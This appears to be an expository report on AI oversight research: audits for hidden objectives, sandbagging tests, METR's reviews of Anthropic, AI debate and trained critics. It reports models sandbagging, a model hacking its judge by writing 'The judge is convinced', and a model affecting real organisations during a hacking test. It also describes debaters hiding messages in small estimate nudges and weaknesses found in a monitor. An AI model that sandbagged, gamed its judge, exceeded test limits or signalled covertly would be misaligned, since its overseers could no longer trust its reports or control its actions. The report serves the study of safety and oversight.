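| Many varied openings for the model to continue, written by another AI | 58.0% |

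Two of these tools made the investigator worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can turn up useful evidence that the investigator then ignores, can't separate from noise, or fails to turn into the right guess. Tools that examine a model's inner workings need access to its weights, but none did as well as the best tools that only fed it text. This seems to conflict with the result from the four teams. The training data may have helped those teams more than the weights did, since the AI investigator never saw any training data.

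Success also varied with the behaviour and with how the model had learned it. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. When a model had learned from example conversations, the tool helped only modestly, and in some versions hardly at all. Nobody knows which kind of training produces models more like one that picks up a bad objective by accident.

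### Auditors who accused honest models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator accuses an honest model. An investigator can also make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right, but a company that received ten allegations about a real model would have to investigate all of them.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, designed their test to penalize false accusations. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can, which might let a dangerous model pass as a weak one. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging, and the other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

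After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. They would have classified two models correctly by accusing all five, and three by accusing none.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still misjudged three of the five. In a practice round with simpler models, ordinary questioning had mostly worked. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a general error rate from so few models and only one team of auditors. They also let the other team build the deception directly into the models, which may have made it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

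Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can train every model this way without first determining which ones are sandbagging.

Automated red teams also produce false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a program that seemed to have found many successful jailbreaks. When people read the transcripts, they found that most were refusals, which the automatic scorer had mistaken for compliance because they quoted the forbidden phrase. According to the same source, typical scorers of this kind detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies.

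Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a scorer flags 45 of them along with 285 of the 950 failures. Only 14% of the reported successes are real. If just 10 attacks succeed and the scorer's error rates stay the same, the figure falls to 3%. A reported jailbreak that no one has read is therefore less likely to be real when the model is safer.

### What a planted flaw can't tell an auditor

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues knew their model's objective, so they could tell which teams had found it. If auditors find nothing in a model that is about to go on sale, there is no known answer to show whether they missed a flaw.

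A clean audit is more reassuring if the auditors usually find flaws that exist. In a hypothetical example, one model in five has a hidden objective, and auditors never accuse an honest model. If they find 58% of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 20% to about 10%. If they find only 20%, it lowers the chance to 17%. The 58% rate comes from AuditBench's best tool, but there is no good reason to expect the same rate for flaws that nobody planted.

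A developer could still compare auditors by mixing a few models with planted flaws and a few harmless decoys in with the real one, much like the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat. This would show which auditors were careless or too quick to accuse, but not whether even the best would recognise a kind of deception nobody had thought to plant.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophe from its models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and concluded that the risk was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called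 their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion is therefore much less reassuring about Anthropic's next models, which will be more capable.

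Jurkovic and colleagues criticized the report's argument more than its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

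There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, because describing weak monitoring might help somebody exploit it. But the omission made the public version more reassuring than the full one. In Milgrom and Roberts's theory, a sophisticated judge compensates by treating omissions as a bad sign. A member of the public could hardly do that without knowing what kind of evidence was missing, so it was useful for someone else to read the full version.

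METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but other evidence, including its own tests, had convinced it, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

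Three times, METR criticised the evidence or the details but accepted the main conclusion. A suspicious reader might think METR was being friendly, but an accurate reviewer would have written the same thing if the risk really was low and the reports were poorly argued. Nothing so far shows which explanation is right. An evaluator with opposed incentives would at least have had a reason to attack the conclusion as hard as the argument, though some of those attacks might have been no better than Team B's.

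### Flaws that came to light through outsiders

Outside evaluators can help uncover problems even before they read any records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how this led to a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so then if it hadn't had to prepare records for METR.

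The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network and found that the model had gone beyond the test. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its normal practice at the time. It published a report on the incident on 4 August, exposing this weakness in its own testing when an evaluator worried only about its reputation might have kept quiet.

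METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal AI agents and found weaknesses in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

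In METR's longest published assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR got free use of Anthropic's models but took no money from the company, so it is independent in the narrow sense used in this report.

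Evaluators who take no fees can still fear losing access to a company's data or a possible future job there. METR relies on Anthropic for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

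Anthropic also kept the right to remove non-public information, and METR kept the right to disclose any removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know how much they are missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it meant. Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

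Evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic changed its terms in October, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

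Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that evaluators inside every leading AI company should check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic and other companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

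Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the task and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

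The point about authority is hard to answer, because Amodei's proposal and the accord, as Anthropic describes them, let each company choose its own evaluator, which was the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed. The point about social ties is serious too, but few people can judge whether a company has trained and monitored an advanced model properly, and many of them have worked or studied with people at the companies. Someone from outside the field might be more independent but notice less.

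Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests another safeguard, which is to make evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Investigators should instead gather evidence and let outside scientists interpret it. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators are competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly one.

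This plan would let people other than the company that grants access judge the evaluators. It would not reward evaluators for finding flaws, but rival researchers and others with a motive to find flaws could search the published evidence. The plan depends on companies' willingness to allow the evidence to be published. Six weeks after Cotra's article appeared, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

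## AI debate: whether a judge decides better when an opponent argues back

Outsiders couldn't check much of the evidence that METR studied at Anthropic. Users have the same problem when an AI system produces work they can't evaluate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who doesn't understand the science can't usefully grade. In AI debate, a second AI system attacks the first one's answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right.

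### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed training AI systems through a debate game. Two AI debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to find fault with the other's answer. Most later experiments have used debaters without this training and measured only whether the judge decides correctly.

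The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater falsely claims that a bridge design is safe, and the supporting calculation runs to 500 pages. The judge can't check all of it, but the other debater can point to the load on one cable, then to the sum on page 212 that produced it. The judge can add up that sum, so the liar must either concede the point or insist on something the judge can see is false.

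Complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require, provides a more exact version of this argument. Suppose that in a chess game Black always has 30 moves to choose from, and an adviser claims that White can force a win within the next ten moves, five by each side. To prove this without an opponent, the adviser would have to show a winning answer to each of the 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences of Black's replies. With an opponent, the judge needs to see only one sequence. The opponent plays Black's best replies, the adviser answers them, and the judge looks at the final position.

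In complexity theory, a judge with limited time and one adviser can check answers to problems in the class NP, which have short proofs. A judge who watches two perfect debaters can decide problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long that takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. This result is only an analogy for human judges, because it assumes that the debaters never miss the best move and that the judge never misjudges the final position.

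Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. When two debaters who saw the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, each to support a different digit, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Researchers usually measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody argues back. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual version, in which researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time, so this version is fairly easy for debate to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant defends whatever answer it came up with, as a chatbot normally does, so a judge who always believes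 a good consultant will usually be right.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic in the bridge example knew where the mistake was, but an obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can easily find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with debates between people.

Suppose a liar claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a quick way to find them on an ordinary computer. The liar splits the claim into two, that the lower half of the possible range contains no factors and that the upper half contains none. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. The liar then splits the chosen claim in the same way. After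 ten rounds, the chance that every guess was right is one in 1,024.

The liar doesn't know where the factor is either, and doesn't need to. (In this example the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but a dispute about medicine or engineering may have no such test.)

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered an answer in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, now gives a probability for each part and no longer has to say which one is false. In the example, the estimator can say that each half of the range has a 50% chance of containing no factor, which already rules out confidence that the number is prime. To win, the prover must pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, but a liar who doesn't know where the factor is can only guess.

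This method can make some honest arguments hard to defend. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. Yet each estimate is wrong by at most one percentage point, and an error that small is hard to prove to a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. In a comment on the method, Irving adds that the prover must know how to answer the claims correctly.

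Irving also thinks that experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to such arguments among the things still needed before developers could rely on debate to align very capable systems.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2025

Most experiments have used free-form debates, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and nobody has to split claims or estimate probabilities. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Many early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer these questions.

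Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result by hiding the passage from the judges and letting the human debaters quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate.

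The hidden passage makes these results hard to interpret. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge information the judge could not have worked out by thinking, so the judge may have gained more from the quotation than from the opposition. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still did better than consultancy when researchers assigned the consultant's side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only on tasks with hidden passages, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

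In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the ability of debaters and judges. Judges did better as their general ability rose, but debaters' success stayed flat. They caution that this simple form of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other.

### A critic that was free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the judge see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, for which they could check every answer. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

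The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer scores badly, even if most answers are correct. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
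|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt halved the third, to 7.3 points. In these pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers. Misses fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms hardly changed. This is a better result than Kovera found with jurors, who became more sceptical of good and bad studies alike after hearing an opposing expert.

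Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since there were only five pairings. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might explain the pattern equally well. In their June rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) themselves write that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges tended to accept plausible arguments when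 both debaters were wrong.

It's unclear whether the successful results came from opposition, because the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary AI judge with some extra help. The researchers agreed that their form of debate isn't adversarial. In this report's terms, the critic was closer to a cooperative rater than to an opposed evaluator.

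Other details also support the idea of a second look. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own, so letting the critic decide would have given almost the same results. The main reason to keep a separate judge is that a developer might not trust the critic, but the critic had no reason to lie in this experiment.

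The second look has to be an examination of the answer. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. A critic that is free to agree also gives the judge information by choosing whether to object. If a critic has to object to every answer, the objection alone is no evidence of a flaw, and the judge must work out whether its content is sound.

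In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) likewise had two AI experts argue only for answers they believed, and found that this consistently beat a single expert. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) move further from opposition because debaters gain by persuading the judge, which may not lead to the truth.

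The closest test of opposition is a version of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to argue against it. Judges accepted the wrong answer less often than in consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed. But this doesn't show that a critic that must disagree works better than one that is free to agree. A direct test would have the same critic review the same answers under both instructions and count the misses and false alarms under each.

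### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who already had an opinion. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Of these, 92 read a debate about the question they had answered and 80 took part in a consultancy. The questions covered ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

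Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, as 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and only four switched the other way. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The result for debate is encouraging but easy to overstate. The 92 people started below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues had made the false statements plausible and recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic. They finished only a little above 50%. The final difference between the two groups, 57.6% against 48.8%, could be due to chance with samples of this size. The researchers also made the consultant argue for the false statement half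 the time, which limited how much consultancy could help.

Even so, random guessing doesn't explain the pattern of changes. If people had guessed again, about half of the 38 who started with the true statement would have abandoned it, but only four did.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested debates about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold stronger opinions. People's judgments improved there too, though by less than in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

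The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows judges to whom the researchers had not assigned any prior belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, ended up slightly worse than chance. Most of the models probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges who lack the necessary information, which is the case Khan and colleagues tested.

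Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion among copies of the same AI model could even do harm. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but adopted one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This benefit of diversity may not extend to every task, since the models in Zhou's panel shared many blind spots on mathematics problems even though they came from three families.

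### Rhetoric that shifted verdicts

Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue for their side, but didn't tell them to exploit particular human weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told one debater to exploit them. They used AI to write 68 debates based on four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story.

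In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four manipulative techniques: repeating an early piece of information as an anchor, slipping in logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or writing at greater length. The manipulative side was sometimes right about the culprit and sometimes wrong. The study had 369 participants after excluding people who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

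The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. An argument that would have persuaded 50 of 100 judges without them would persuade about 59 with them. The effect remained even though the opponent could reply in every debate.

The estimate applies to a selected set of debates. Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models, kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The average piece of jargon or padding may therefore affect people less than estimated. But a debater trying to win would also discard techniques that don't work, so the selection is reasonably close to what a determined liar would do.

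None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for length, and the study had too few participants per technique to tell them apart. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, which may explain some of their effect. The study is good evidence that presentation matters, but it is not enough to determine which technique a judge should guard against most.

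Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may mean noticing manipulation protects people. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may also be more inclined to call an argument manipulative once they have rejected it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the same side always opened in each, so the difference may partly reflect which mysteries were easier. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

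### Fact-checks that made judges worse

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a test published in April 2026, found that letting the judge check a few claims, an obvious remedy for rhetoric, can be worse than allowing no checks. The test used 106 questions about three invented worlds, each with its own history and politics. Both debaters could read a description of the world, but the judge could only ask another AI model, the fact-checker, whether the description supported a particular statement.

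The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The debaters and the larger judge were the same model, with 70 billion parameters.

| Fact-checks allowed | 70-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The 1.9% figure is impressive because that judge knew nothing about the worlds except what the debaters wrote. However, some of the success may have come from the answers themselves, since the test did not include a judge who saw the two answers without a debate. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others.

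The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from the fact-checker. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The fact-checker answered no instead of saying that the text didn't address the point, and the judge then distrusted the honest debater. Better instructions for the fact-checker might prevent this.

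The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe the rest. A liar can encourage this mistake by including many accurate but irrelevant details. Elasky and colleagues found that judges need to check the critic's claims, but a judge who can make only one or two checks must also recognise which claims the answer depends on.

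### What a correct verdict leaves unchecked

All of these studies count a debate as a success if the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them for reasons of its own. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a medicine is safe, but takes all its examples from studies that make one manufacturer look good. The judge reaches the right verdict on the medicine but thinks better of the manufacturer than the full evidence supports.

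Holland and colleagues analyse this in a formal kind of debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater estimates the probability of the next result, and the other can object. If it does, the judge checks that one estimate and rejects it only if the error exceeds a small tolerance. Within that tolerance, the first debater can nudge its estimates in a consistent direction without affecting its chance of winning. Each nudge reveals very little, but over many rounds the nudges can add up to a substantial message about something the judge never asked about.

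As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent also look for small errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only the strategy they studied. The opponent needs this additional task because a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to mention slanting that doesn't change the verdict.

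## Training AI critics that are rewarded for finding faults

Most of the critics in the debate experiments were ordinary language models that researchers had told to object or to argue for one side. Developers can also train a critic by rewarding its objections, and what it learns depends on who decides which objections to reward. The first trained critics had no opponent and advised human reviewers.

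### Critics that help human reviewers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw eight suggestions from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide.

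Reviewers found the planted flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% of the time without. The people who wrote the summaries, and so knew where the flaw was, judged 71% of objections valid when reviewers had suggestions and 73% when they didn't. But reviewers with suggestions made more objections, and valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The models also seemed to recognise some flawed summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them.

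These models only copied human critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used rewards to train a critic called CriticGPT. Paid contractors hid bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several AI critiques of the altered program, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to earn high ratings. Because the contractors knew about the hidden bug, they could see which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were good.

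CriticGPT caught far more hidden bugs than contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and decided in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors substantially lowered the ratings of 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. These answers also had no planted bug to check the critiques against, so a contractor could have believed a false objection.

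The critic also invented bugs, and the versions that invented more caught more real ones. A longer list of objections is more likely to include real bugs as well as invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance would train the best models. Contractors who edited the critic's output invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without it.

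By late 2025 OpenAI was using an AI code reviewer every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer examined every change that staff proposed to OpenAI's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of the project by the software company ZenML, reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it then caught fewer bugs, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong.

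These figures measure how useful developers found the comments, so they don't account for bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer also uses the same underlying model as the program that writes the code, so the two may share blind spots. Trębacz warned that developers could rely on the reviewer too much and that models could learn to game its checks.

### A critic that gains what the proposer loses

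In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can stop a model from hacking its judge during training. A proposer writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic writes a short critique of it, and a judge reads both and votes on whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

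One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with different instructions for each, and is trained in both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. The judge model gets about 67% of the problems right when it tries to solve them itself. The proposer's accuracy starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it. Kenton and colleagues don't use the correct answers in training, but use them afterwards to measure the results.

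They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes of a verdict. If A is the number of right answers accepted, R the number of wrong answers rejected, M the misses and F the false alarms, then

MCC = (A·R − M·F) / √((A + M)(A + F)(R + M)(R + F))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge who guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge who accepts 630 of those and 60 of the 300 wrong ones has an accuracy of 87% and an MCC of 0.69. If the judge later accepts 693 right answers and 270 wrong ones, accuracy falls to 72%, but the MCC falls to 0.22. Accuracy stays fairly high because most of the answers are right, so a judge who accepts nearly all of them is usually correct.

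| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised accuracy to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval (72.6%) and training on correct answers (77.3%). Keeping accuracy from falling after it peaks is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

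Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the proposer learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in its solutions. With a weaker judge, for example, it wrote "The judge is convinced". 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge also became less thorough, and its evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer didn't learn to impersonate anyone. It still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

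The result is encouraging but comes from few runs: three without a critic, four with one, and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but admit this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. When training with a critic, they also used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower learning alone might delay hacking. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

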